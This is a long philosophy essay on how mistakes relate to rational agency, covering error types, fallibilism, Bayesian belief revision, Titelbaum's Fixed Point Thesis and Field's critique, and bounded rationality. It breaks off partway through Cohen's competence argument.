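# Mistakes and rational agency, and how revisable belief and attention to context reduce error

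## What counts as a mistake, and what counts as irrational

Philosophers call an agent rational when its beliefs and decisions fit the reasons and evidence it has. A mistake is an error in belief, reasoning or action. Some mistakes involve no faulty reasoning, and an agent that reasons badly can still arrive at a true belief by luck. Insanity is a separate concept with its own clinical and legal meanings. Philosophers disagree about how many mistakes a rational agent can make, partly because "mistake" covers several different things.

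In a hypothetical case, a man's heart drug has built up to a poisonous level in his blood, causing nausea and a slow pulse. He goes to a clinic, where the doctor wrongly diagnoses a stomach infection. The doctor could have made this mistake in at least four ways.

Suppose a doctor suspects poisoning and orders three blood tests, knowing that each misses one poisoned patient in three. All three come back normal, so she weighs the results correctly and moves on to the next most likely cause. If the patient was in fact poisoned, her mistake is a false belief, but she has not been irrational.

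Or suppose she copies the man's daily dose from a letter and drops a zero, writing 25 micrograms instead of 250. Poisoning would be very unlikely at 25 micrograms, so she sets it aside and orders no test. This is a slip in carrying out a known procedure, because she knows how to copy a number but fails to do so this time.

In another version she orders one test, it comes back normal, and she drops the idea of poisoning at once. She knows the test misses some cases, and she would usually allow for that. Her inference is faulty because, by a standard she accepts, the result did not support her conclusion.

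Finally, she may believe that a normal test result always rules out a condition, however often the test misses it. She applies this rule carefully and without error, but her standard of reasoning is wrong.

The faulty inference and the wrong standard would look identical in the patient's notes, since the evidence and the conclusion are the same. But when a colleague mentions the misses, the doctor who made a faulty inference will probably see the problem right away, while the doctor with the wrong standard will defend what she did and do it again with the next patient.

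Safety researchers draw nearly the same distinctions but use the word "mistake" more narrowly. In *Understanding adverse events*, the psychologist James Reason (1995) separates slips and lapses, which are failures of execution, from mistakes, which are failures of planning or problem solving, because each type of error has its own mechanism and calls for its own remedy. Ferner and Aronson's classification of medication errors also subdivides mistakes. According to Medical Algorithms' *Classification of Ferner and Aronson for Human Error*, a mistake can be an error of knowledge, the use of a bad rule, or the misuse of a good one. The last two match the doctor's wrong standard and her faulty inference quite closely. Under both schemes, the dropped zero is an error but not a mistake. Ordinary English calls it a mistake, and this wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open which mistakes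 count against the agent's rationality.

### Failures of truth and failures of reasoning

Whether the doctor with the three misleading tests made an error depends on the definition. Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes, excludes failures due to "the intervention of some chance agency". By that definition she may have made no error, since bad luck explains the outcome. By contrast, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher writes in *The Ways of Error* (2009) that someone deceived by false information is certainly in error about the facts, but is not culpable unless they ought to have known better.

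Rescher more usefully distinguishes substantive error, which is reaching the wrong result, from procedural error, which is going about things in an unsuitable way. Someone who asks a garage mechanic for medical advice commits a procedural error even if the advice happens to be right. Rescher also imagines an operator who must throw the left-hand switch when a light turns green and the right-hand switch when it turns red. The operator confuses red with green and left with right, but the two confusions cancel, so he always throws the correct switch.

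So whether a belief is true doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was good. When the doctor relies on three misleading tests, her belief is false but her reasoning is good. When she makes a faulty inference or uses a wrong rule, her reasoning is bad, and it would still be bad if the man had turned out to have a stomach infection after all.

The slip is harder to classify. The doctor reasons soundly from the figure she wrote down, so the copying error looks like a failure of execution that gives good reasoning a false premise. But slips also happen inside reasoning. Smith (2016), in *Concluding Remarks on Fallibility and the Moral Implications of Beliefs*, gives the example of a person who understands the rules of addition but still makes a mistake adding a long column of numbers. That person reasons badly if we judge the particular piece of reasoning, but not if we judge their competence.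 Much of the later dispute about rational error depends on which of these we judge.

How much harm a mistake does is a separate question from how irrational it is. A zero dropped from a dose can kill a patient, while a bad rule about tests may do no damage for years.

There is also a general argument against treating false belief as irrational in itself. An agent that believes nothing avoids every false belief but also misses every truth. According to *The Ways of Error*, any workable method of forming beliefs lets in some falsehoods, and tightening it to keep them out also keeps out truths. A doctor who refused to diagnose anyone would never misdiagnose, but nobody would consider her a model of rationality. The argument applies only to false beliefs that come from reasonable methods, so it does not excuse the doctor who ignored what she knew about the test.

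### Fallible agents and revisable beliefs

An agent is fallible if it can be wrong. A belief is revisable if its holder can and would change it given enough evidence against it. An agent can be fallible without having revisable beliefs, and vice versa. People often confuse the two, perhaps because those who admit they could be wrong also tend to be willing to change their minds.

The doctor with the bad rule is fallible, and if no record of missed cases would change her mind, her belief in the rule is not revisable. An agent can also be infallible and still have revisable beliefs. An example is a calculator that adds numbers by a method that cannot produce a wrong total, but withdraws any total that a second check contradicts. It never asserts a falsehood, so it is infallible within its domain. Yet a faulty second check would make it give up a true answer and suspend judgement, so its beliefs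 are revisable.

Admitting that one is fallible is not by itself a reason to revise a particular belief. Smith takes this point from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that being aware one may be mistaken means having a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in the particular case. A doctor who doubted every diagnosis because doctors are fallible would not know which ones to check.

Fallibilism is the philosophical thesis that no belief ever has conclusive support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, a careful thinker could still find room for rational doubt however good the evidence. The thesis is about evidence, so it holds whether or not anyone feels doubt. It applies even to "2 + 2 = 4", which could not be false. A person may believe it because an unreliable teacher once said so, and that way of forming beliefs could easily have produced a false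 one. Fallibilism does not imply that beliefs are in fact false. Rescher's *Fallibilism* (1998) describes scientific claims as provisional estimates and holds that knowledge is still possible on those terms.

The term comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician who founded pragmatism. Peirce worked for over thirty years as a physical scientist, making exact measurements of gravity among other things, and he knew that repeated measurements of one quantity never quite agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains that he thought scientific inquiry would eventually converge on the truth, but that inquirers at any given moment cannot tell how far off they are. He was not a sceptic, and held that one should not assume any genuine question is unanswerable. His first rule of reason was that to learn, one must desire to learn, and he drew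 from it the corollary "Do not block the way of inquiry."

Karl Popper, the twentieth century's best-known fallibilist, traced the idea to Socrates in his 1960 lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, and named Nicholas of Cusa and Erasmus as its revivers. Two years later, in an addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he discussed the feeling of just seeing that something is true. According to the summary in *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), he thought this feeling was real and in a way indispensable, but also dangerously misleading. His remedy was to hold both theories and standards tentatively and reconsider them when problems and objections arise. Including standards matters for the doctor with the bad rule, because more facts about this one patient will not help her unless she is also willing to question how she weighs them.

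### How far a belief should move

"Sufficient contrary evidence" is vague, but probability theory can make it exact. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated agent holds at 0.8 prove true.

It is often easier to work with odds, which divide the credence that a belief is true by the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.99 is odds of 0.99 to 0.01, or 99 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence, then takes a simple form:

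new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. An observation that is three times more likely if the belief is false has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so it divides the odds that the belief is true by three.

Suppose an agent holds a belief with 0.99 confidence and then makes a series of independent observations, each three times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true.

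| Contrary observations | Odds that the belief is true | Credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 11 to 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 11 to 9 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 11 to 27 | 0.29 |

After four observations the belief is still slightly more likely true than false, because the combined evidence against it (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81) does not outweigh the initial odds of 99 to 1 in its favor. A fifth observation raises the evidence against it to 243 and lowers the credence to 0.29. An agent that abandoned the belief after one contrary observation would make a faulty inference, and so would an agent that still held it at 0.99 after five. An agent can therefore treat a belief as revisable and still keep it through a fair amount of contrary evidence. An agent that reasons correctly may also end up wrong, since a credence of 0.29 leaves a real chance that the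 belief is true.

The amount of evidence needed to overturn a belief depends heavily on the agent's initial credence. Peirce estimated that no truth of science deserves a bet at odds longer than about a trillion to one. Bringing a belief held at those odds below one half would take 26 such observations, each of which divides the odds by three. That is a lot, but an agent could collect them. A credence of exactly 1 has infinite odds, which remain infinite however many times they are divided by three. An agent with that credence may well be right, but no evidence of this kind could convince it otherwise.

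The same arithmetic applies to the doctor. Suppose that before any test she puts the probability of poisoning at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and that the test always comes back normal in patients who are not poisoned. Since it also comes back normal in one poisoned patient in three, a normal result is three times as likely if the patient is not poisoned. One normal result lowers the odds to 4 to 3, a credence of 0.57. Poisoning is still more likely than not, so the doctor who dropped the diagnosis after one test reasoned badly. Three normal results, if the misses are independent, lower the odds to 4 to 27 and the credence to 0.13. The doctor who looked elsewhere after three tests was therefore right to do so, even though her patient was the one poisoned patient in 27 whom all three tests would miss.

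The bad rule does the most damage because it treats a normal result as impossible in a poisoned patient. Someone who follows it and sees a normal result drops her credence in poisoning to 0, and by Bayes' rule nothing she learns afterwards can raise it. A wrong standard of reasoning can therefore make a revisable belief unrevisable.

### Which standard the agent has to meet

All of this assumes an agent that can do the necessary calculations. *The Ways of Error* traces false beliefs to two human failings, lack of information and incompetent handling of the information people have. Under an ideal standard of rationality, only the lack of information is an excuse. An agent's beliefs must be fully coherent, meaning that they agree with one another as logic and the rules of probability require, however much calculation that takes. Under a standard fitted to limited agents, rationality depends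 on how well an agent uses the time, memory and skill it has, so some incompetent handling is excusable too.

The two standards can conflict. An ideally coherent agent gives the correct total of a long column of figures a credence of 1, because the total follows from the figures. A clerk who has added the column once, and who knows that one in twenty of her totals is wrong, has good reason to give her answer a credence of 0.95. Her doubt is a defect by the ideal standard, but the standard for limited agents requires it.

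A doctor with ten minutes per patient is in a similar position. Over a year, she might do better with a quick rule that sometimes fails than with a full calculation she has no time to finish. When the rule fails, has she been irrational, or only unlucky to face a case her method could not get right?

Philosophers have taken three main positions on rational error. The first is that a rational agent can hold false beliefs, but every error of reasoning is to that extent a failure of rationality. The second is that a rational agent with limited means will sometimes reason wrongly, because the methods that work best for it overall fail in some cases. The third is that rational standards apply only to agents that can reason wrongly, and that this capacity is part of what makes the standards apply to them.

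## The view that errors of reasoning are failures of rationality

On the strict view, the doctor misled by three blood tests was rational, but the doctor who stopped considering poisoning after one normal result and the doctor with the bad rule were not. A long shift or a bad teacher might explain why those two reasoned badly, but would not make their beliefs rational.

The case for this view starts with coherence, because two credences can conflict so badly that we know something is wrong without checking the facts.

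### A loss in any weather

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. A bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60 to her, and so is a bet that pays 1 if it does not. She will therefore pay 1.20 for the pair. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

Credences that add up to less than 1 also guarantee a loss. With 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, she would sell both bets for a total of 0.80 and then owe 1 whatever the weather. She avoids a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 1. More generally, an agent whose credences obey the rules of probability expects to break even on any set of bets priced at those credences, so no such set can lose in every possible case. Philosophers call this the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s.

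According to the argument, the fault lies in holding both credences of 0.6 together. Either might be reasonable by itself, and the argument doesn't show which one to change. It also doesn't show that coherent credences fit the evidence. For example, someone in a desert can coherently be 0.99 confident of rain and 0.01 confident of a dry day.

An obvious objection is that the agent could refuse to bet, or notice that she is about to pay 1.20 for a certain 1. The argument assumes that she values two bets together at the sum of their separate values, and if she doesn't, she can keep both her money and her credences. The best reply is that her valuations are inconsistent even if nobody offers her the bets, and the lost money is only a symptom of this. She values a sure payment of 1 at 1.20 when it comes as two bets and at 1.00 when it comes as cash.

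The argument covers credences, and outright belief may work differently. An author might have 0.99 confidence in each of the 200 claims in her book. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 0.13, so she should also think that the book probably contains an error. Her credences are coherent, but if she outright believes each claim and also believes that one of them is false, her beliefs cannot all be true. In *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?*, Clayton Littlejohn (2024) argues that a rational thinker can have inconsistent beliefs, partly because the alternatives are excessive caution or the dogmatic conviction that one makes no mistakes. If he is right, a defender of the strict view should state the demand for coherence in terms of credences.

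### Certainty about logic

The betting argument also applies to logic. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that it will either rain or not rain would sell, for 0.90, a bet that is certain to pay 1. To avoid a sure loss, she needs a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including those she cannot recognize. This requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is an axiom of probability theory.

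Michael Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), derives the demand without relying on numbers or bets, from the principle that an agent should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. It would be very odd, for example, to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Every claim entails every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in any case where the claim does. So an agent must be at least as confident of each logical truth as of anything else she believes.

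Titelbaum lists four objections:

- There are infinitely many logical truths, and nobody can have attitudes toward them all.
- Some are so obscure that missing them is no rational failing.
- Rational requirements concern how attitudes fit together, so they should not dictate an attitude to any single proposition.
- Logical truths are not special. Daniel Garber compared ignorance of the smallest prime above a million with ignorance of how many books the Library of Congress holds, and thought neither more irrational than the other.

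He answers the worry about infinity by applying the demand for certainty only to truths the agent has some attitude toward. He would answer the worry about obscurity by limiting the demand to truths that are obvious or accessible enough to her, though he takes no stand on whether this limit is needed. He finds the last two objections harder, and replies to both that anyone who drops the demand also loses requirements on inference that everybody wants to keep.

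A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an agent knows that Socrates is human but is not certain that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal. She spreads her credence like this:

| | Socrates is mortal | Socrates is not mortal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All humans are mortal | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Not all humans are mortal | 0.18 | 0.02 |

She assigns a credence of 0.20 to an impossible case, in which all humans are mortal but Socrates is not. As a result, her credence that all humans are mortal is 0.80, but her credence that Socrates is mortal is only 0.78, although the first claim entails the second. Worse, if she learns that Socrates is mortal, which confirms the generalization, her credence in it falls to 0.77 (her 0.60 credence that both claims are true, divided by 0.78).

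This is a good argument for requiring certainty about some logical truths, but a weaker one for requiring it about all of them. Garber and Ellery Eells built versions of probability theory that allow doubt about truths like the one in the example. As Titelbaum notes, those versions still require certainty about the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". Keeping some requirements on inference and dropping others may be sensible for an agent with limited memory and time.

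### From akrasia to the Fixed Point Thesis

Titelbaum then makes a parallel claim about beliefs concerning rationality itself. His Fixed Point Thesis is that "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis covers only a priori matters, which an agent can settle by reflection without further facts about the world. Someone who misreads a rational requirement that Frank wrote on a napkin may form a false belief about what rationality requires, but the thesis does not cover this mistake because it is about handwriting.

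The doctor with the bad rule is a clear case, since she is wrong about how to weigh a test result. The doctor who made a faulty inference isn't covered, because she has no false belief about the standards. Many people infer badly without having thought about what rationality requires. On the strict view, they go wrong in a simpler way, because their beliefs break a requirement.

An agent's overall state is the set of all her beliefs and intentions at one time. Her situation is whatever determines which states are rational for her, such as her evidence and perhaps her past beliefs. A situation permits a state if the state would have no rational flaw in that situation. It requires an attitude if every state it permits includes that attitude, and forbids the attitude if none does. The Fixed Point Thesis is the claim that no situation permits a false a priori belief about which states any situation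 permits.

The main premise is that akrasia, acting or believing against one's own judgement, is irrational. Titelbaum calls this the Akratic Principle, according to which no situation permits having an attitude while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in one's current situation. *Logical Akrasia* records that he restated it in nearly the same words in 2019. The principle rules out the combination without specifying whether to give up the attitude or the belief. He supports it with Richard Feldman's observation that someone who violates it is one short step from thinking "x, but it's irrational for me to believe x".

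Brian Weatherson offers a possible counterexample to the principle. Frances correctly believes that she may lie to prevent a serious wrong, until brilliant Kantian professors give her strong arguments that lying is always immoral. A man with an axe then comes to the door looking for her flatmate. Weatherson says she should lie, and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors about lying, such as their expertise or track record, is equally a reason to do what they recommend. If the reasons for lying are strong enough to settle what she should intend, they also count against what the professors told her. Titelbaum seems right about what is rational for Frances, though what she morally ought to do may depend on other things.

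A short proof, which Titelbaum calls No Way Out, leads from the Akratic Principle to a restricted version of the thesis. With the doctor as the example, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose her situation requires her to suspect poisoning, but also permits her to believe that rationality forbids this suspicion.
2. Then her situation permits some overall state that contains the belief that rationality forbids the suspicion.
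3. Since her situation requires the suspicion, every state it permits contains the suspicion, including this one.
4. So this state contains both the suspicion and the belief that rationality forbids it.
5. By the Akratic Principle no situation permits such a state, which contradicts step 2.

So nobody can rationally believe that her own situation forbids an attitude it in fact requires, which Titelbaum calls the Special Case Thesis. This is a surprising result from such a modest premise, because it means that an agent's total evidence can never support this particular falsehood, no matter who taught her.

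A similar proof covers the reverse mistake, in which an agent believes that her situation requires something it forbids. Skipper shows in *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat* that this proof needs only a slightly stronger principle, which also rules out lacking an attitude that one believes rationality requires.

### Mistakes about other situations

The argument is harder for the full thesis, which also covers situations the agent is not in. Titelbaum starts with the simple rule that an agent may and must believe what people tell her. If somebody tells her that rationality forbids believing what people say, the rule requires her to believe it, and she then has a belief that she herself takes to be forbidden. The rule leads to akrasia, so it cannot be correct as it stands.

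An exception for testimony that contradicts the rule does not fully solve the problem, because several rules together can still cause it. Suppose an agent sees that she has hands, and somebody tells her, "Either rationality forbids believing testimony, or you have no hands." That statement doesn't contradict the rule about testimony, so she believes it. She also follows a rule about perception and believes that she has hands. From these two beliefs she deduces that rationality forbids believing testimony, even though one of them came from testimony.

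Titelbaum's remedy is to add the same exception to every rule, so that no rule ever permits a belief that contradicts an a priori truth about rationality. A narrower exception, limited to truths about the agent's current situation, would also prevent akrasia, but he rejects it as ad hoc. The agent can presumably work out by reflection whatever stops misleading evidence from justifying false beliefs about what rationality requires in her own situation, and she can reflect just as well on other situations.

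The weakest step in the argument is the move from one's own current situation to other situations. Skipper accepts the result for the current situation but denies that it extends further. In his example, Mary rationally believes that her son Peter is a brilliant pianist. She then reads a study showing that most parents overrate their children. Her judgement was unbiased, but she now has good reason to think it wasn't, and she concludes that she was never entitled to it. That conclusion is a false belief about what her earlier situation permitted, but it is not akratic, because the study has put her in a new situation. On Skipper's view, any falsehood about rationality is permissible to believe in some situation, and an agent only has to avoid believing it while she is in the situation it describes. This answers much of the charge of being ad hoc, since the Akratic Principle itself mentions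 only the agent's current situation.

The difference matters in a case that Titelbaum considers the best objection to his view. Greg does a calculation correctly, but a thousand people he knows to be better mathematicians then tell him that his figures entail the opposite answer. Under the full thesis, Greg would make a rational error if he came to believe them. Titelbaum concedes that this feels preposterous. He suggests that our trust in experts is a habit that works in ordinary cases and that we wrongly extend to this one. Williamson, in *Epistemological Ambivalence*, describes a similar case, in which a mathematician has a valid proof and distinguished senior colleagues wrongly insist that it contains a subtle fallacy. He expects her to feel torn, as most people probably would. On Skipper's version, Greg can defer to the experts because hearing from them changes his situation. A drawback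 of this version is that a rational agent can be wrong about what rationality required of her an hour ago.

### Field's inconsistent triad

Claire Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, rejects the Fixed Point Thesis. She presents the problem as three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true, at least if rationality never makes inconsistent demands:

- The requirements of rationality apply to all agents, whatever their situation.
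- One of those requirements is the Enkratic Principle, which tells agents not to believe that rationality requires a belief while failing to hold that belief.
- A rational agent can be mistaken about any subject, including what rationality requires.

*Giving Up the Enkratic Principle* (Field 2020) illustrates the conflict with an example. Suppose rationality forbids believing contradictions. A first-year student takes logic with a defender of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. After a term of hearing the best arguments for it, she believes that rationality sometimes requires contradictory beliefs. She then sees the graffiti "The writing on this wall is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. If she believes that this sentence is both true and false, she breaks the actual requirement. If she keeps her new view of rationality but does not believe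 the contradiction, she breaks the Enkratic Principle. If she gives up that view, she ignores her evidence.

A defender of the Fixed Point Thesis can respond by denying that the third claim holds for beliefs about rationality. On this view, the student's belief about contradictions was never rational, no matter how good the course was. Field thinks nobody has given an adequate argument for this exception.

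She objects to Titelbaum's suggestion that every agent has a priori justification for the truth about what rationality requires of them, and that no experience can outweigh this justification. If this is a factual claim about all agents, she says, it can't be established without looking at them. If it follows from what a rational requirement is, someone needs to explain why. Most recent defenders of a priori justification think that other evidence can defeat it. Titelbaum also can't say that the requirements are too obvious to doubt, because philosophers disagree about how logic bears on belief, and requirements that vary with the situation will be subtler than basic logic.

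These are fair criticisms of the explanation, but they don't undermine No Way Out, since that proof relies only on the Akratic Principle and not on any claim about where justification comes from. They do threaten the step to other situations, which relies on some such explanation. Field accepts that the Enkratic Principle may well imply the Fixed Point Thesis, but points out that one could take this as a reason to reject the principle. Whether that is reasonable depends on how strange a rational akratic agent would be.

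Her other target is an argument in Littlejohn, in *Stop Making Sense?* (2015). He thinks agents are liable to the requirements of rationality much as citizens are liable to tax, just by being subject to them. Rationality is competence in handling reasons, and someone with false beliefs about what rationality requires shows incompetence at exactly that. Field asks what it takes to "fail to understand" a requirement:

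- If lacking true beliefs about the requirements is enough, then nearly everyone is incompetent. Most people avoid contradictions without having any view about whether rationality forbids them.
- If it takes a false belief, those people are safe, but someone who reasons perfectly while holding a false theory of reasoning counts as incompetent. Field sees no reason to treat her worse than a person with no theory at all.

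Field adds that skilled people often have false beliefs about what their skill involves. A fielder who catches every ball may give a completely wrong account of how she does it, but nobody would conclude that she catches badly.

The fielder example is a good objection to the argument from competence. It less clearly defends the perfect reasoner with the false theory, because her theory is itself one of her beliefs and conflicts with the others. Titelbaum cites Nomy Arpaly, who argues that an agent who is wrong about what rationality requires can still do better by reasoning well than by following her own theory, but grants that the false theory is a flaw. Both points can be true, so a state can be better than the alternatives and still be flawed.

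### The three remaining exits

If Field is right that the Fixed Point Thesis has no good support, three ways out remain. All of them are costly.

One is to accept that the requirements of rationality sometimes conflict, so that whatever the student believes about the graffiti, she violates one of them. The drawback is that a theory of rationality then gives her no way to comply. Christensen (2021) accepts such dilemmas in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, and concentrates on cases that do not look paradoxical. Knoks, in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, softens this position by treating the requirements as ideals that can give way to one another instead of as strict rules. Titelbaum could accept dilemmas too. His thesis is that no state with a false belief about rationality is flawless, and that remains true even if in some situations no state is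 flawless.

Field herself responded differently in 2020, by giving up the Enkratic Principle. On her view, rationality doesn't require an agent's beliefs to agree with her beliefs about what she ought to believe. Such agreement is only a fallible sign that she is blameless. In *Embracing Incoherence*, Field goes further and argues that rationality sometimes requires a mismatch. The student should then refuse to believe the contradiction while still thinking that rationality requires her to believe it. It is hard to imagine the student explaining this position to anyone. *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality* offers a compromise, in which a person's evidence can support a claim like "p, but my evidence doesn't support p" even though nobody could rationally believe it.

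The last option is to deny that the requirements apply to everyone. What the student ought to believe would then depend on her own perspective, including her false views about rationality, and she could rationally believe the contradiction. Littlejohn thinks this leads to a kind of anarchy, because misleading evidence could cancel any requirement. He compares rational belief with fitting emotion. Even if someone had strong evidence for a theory that animals happily basking in the sun deserve anger, it would still not be fitting to be angry at them. The comparison is persuasive for simple cases like contradictions, but less so for disputed cases, where nobody can say with confidence what the fitting response is.

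Of the three, accepting dilemmas preserves the most of the strict view. It fits the student's sense that something is wrong whichever option she chooses, and no one has to call an akratic state flawless. But accepting them means giving up the hope that a rational agent can always avoid fault.

### Justified, or only excused

Some philosophers go further and say that a false belief is never justified. Field finds this view in work by Littlejohn and Jonathan Sutton, among others. They hold that only knowledge meets the standard for justified belief, and nobody can know a falsehood. On this view, the doctor with the three misleading tests had an unjustified belief, and at most an excuse for it. The view has some appeal because people who do harm through an innocent misunderstanding usually say they had an excuse, not that what they did was right.

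This theory wrongly puts very different people in the same category. Field describes someone who grew up in a cult that taught her to ignore the dictates of reason. She has an excuse for her false beliefs because she never had a chance to learn better. The doctor also has an excuse, but the doctor reasoned well, while the cult's victim reasoned badly. Classifying both only as "unjustified but excused" misses this difference.

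Defenders can reply that the doctor was rational and the victim was not. Littlejohn separates rationality from justification in this way, and says that certain kinds of excuse require rationality. The doctor's excuse is that she reasoned well, so the victim must have a different kind of excuse. But as Field observes, this reply works only if false beliefs can be rational. The stricter claim about justification therefore depends on the milder claim about rationality, and the remaining dispute is mostly about how to use the word "justified".

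### Judging states, not agents

The strict view sounds harsh because "irrational" sounds like a criticism of a person. Titelbaum says that he evaluates states, not agents, and that he is not assigning praise or blame. He also doesn't claim that agents ought to adopt only flawless states. He has real people in mind, not idealized ones, and thinks it is useful to know what is wrong with their beliefs even if no real person could correct all of it.

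This removes much of the dispute. The doctor with the bad rule may have learned it from a respected teacher and applied it carefully for years. She can be conscientious and blameless even though her beliefs are rationally flawed. The same is true of the cult's victim, and of the person who knows how to add but gets a long column wrong. Field draws much the same distinction between whether someone's attitudes meet the requirements and whether that person deserves blame. She compares Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. He does what morality requires but earns no praise for it.

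The remaining disagreement is about the states themselves. Titelbaum holds that the logic student's state is flawed as soon as she believes the false theory. Field says that her evidence requires her to believe it, so the belief is not a flaw. Deciding whether the student deserves blame would not settle this. The distinction doesn't help with Greg either, because he wants to know whether to keep his answer, and telling him that nobody will blame him either way doesn't answer that question.

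It also matters for the doctor with the bad rule. If her training made her beliefs flawless, she has nothing to correct until new evidence arrives. On the strict view, she already has an error to correct, and she could find it by thinking harder about what she knows.

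## The view that a rational agent with limited means will sometimes reason wrongly

Thinking harder takes time, though, and the doctor has thousands of other beliefs that might need the same attention. On the tolerant view of rational error, an agent is therefore rational if it makes good use of the time, memory and skill it has, and corrects the errors it finds. Such an agent will sometimes reason wrongly, because every method it has the means to use fails in some cases.

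### Why nobody can check everything

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who developed a theory of "minimal rationality" in the 1980s, asked what it would take to make sure that a set of beliefs is consistent. The obvious method is to check every combination of true and false. Two independent claims have four combinations, and each further claim doubles the number. With 140 claims, the number of combinations has 43 digits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all, longer than the universe has existed.

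The figure slightly overstates the difficulty because it is based on trying every combination, which is the crudest method. Programs that skip the hopeless combinations often solve far larger problems in seconds. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Cherniak's own standard is much lower. A minimally rational agent makes some of the sound inferences open to it and removes some of its inconsistencies, especially those that bear on what it is doing. The doctor should notice if a patient's drug record contradicts a colleague's note, but she can overlook a clash between two things she once read about Roman history. This is sensible, but "some" is so vague that we can rarely use the standard to show that someone has reasoned badly.

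Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s, suggested a more definite rule, which he called satisficing. An agent can rationally take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and may choose one of seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without looking at the other five. One of those might have paid more, but she has saved the effort of checking them.

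### When a cheap method beats an exact one

Satisficing still leaves open how good is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths answer by putting a price on thinking:

value of a method = expected worth of its results − expected cost of running it

A method's value depends partly on what else the agent could have done with the same time and attention. A method is resource-rational if no other method the agent's brain can run has a higher value in that situation. The agent doesn't have to work out for herself which method is best, since that would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and childhood development have already found most of the shortcuts people use.

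In an invented game, a method that often errs can win. The game lasts an hour, and each question has two possible answers, one of which has a probability of 0.7 given the player's evidence. An exact reasoner spends 100 seconds working out which answer is likelier, picks it, and is right 70% of the time. A second player imagines one way things might be and gives the answer that fits it. If the likelier answer comes to her mind 70% of the time, she is right on 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but she needs only one second. A third player imagines five possibilities, one second each, and gives the answer that fits most of them. Every player also spends nine seconds reading and answering each question.

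| Method | Seconds per question | Share correct | Questions in an hour | Correct answers | Correct minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 10 | 0.58 | 360 | 209 | 58 |
| Majority of five samples | 14 | 0.63 | 257 | 163 | 69 |
| Exact calculation | 109 | 0.70 | 33 | 23 | 13 |

The exact reasoner does best on any single question but has the lowest score over the hour. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the player who takes one sample wins. If each wrong answer loses a point, taking five samples works better than taking one, so a larger penalty for errors justifies more thought.

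In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) reach the same conclusion more generally. They find that, under reasonable assumptions about how long a sample takes, making many quick decisions based on very few samples may be the best strategy over a long period. They also think people do this. In one experiment they discuss, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the ideal answer, but the spread of individual guesses matched the actual spread of probabilities. People differ in what they know about cakes, so this alone doesn't show that each of them was sampling. Studies in which one person guesses several times provide better evidence, because those guesses have independent errors, as separate samples would.

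### Four cards and 128 students

Some errors are hard to blame on a shortage of time. The psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied a puzzle that needs almost no calculation, which Stich (1985) describes in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* There are four cards, and a mask covers half of each:

| Card | Left half | Right half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | circle | masked |
| b | no circle | masked |
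| c | masked | circle |
| d | masked | no circle |

The question is which masks one must remove to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right. The answer is (a) and (d), because only these two could break the rule by having a circle on the left and none on the right. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. The two most common wrong answers were (a) and (c) together, and (a) alone.

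The experimenters then asked some of the people who had chosen only (a) to remove the masks from both (a) and (d), and there was a circle under each. Many of them agreed that card (d) made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only card (a).

People do much better with familiar material. When envelopes replaced the cards and the rule became "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (five old British pence), 22 of 24 people chose correctly.

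L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1981 that no experiment of this kind could show people to be irrational. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics. A speaker's competence is the set of grammatical rules she has internalized, and her performance is what she actually says, including slips of the tongue and sentences she loses track of. Bad performance doesn't show that her grammar is wrong. Cohen thought the same was true of reasoning, for the following reasons:

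1. The only evidence for a theory of how people ought to reason is their intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. The theory is the simplest set of principles that captures most of those intuitions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning has to use the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way.
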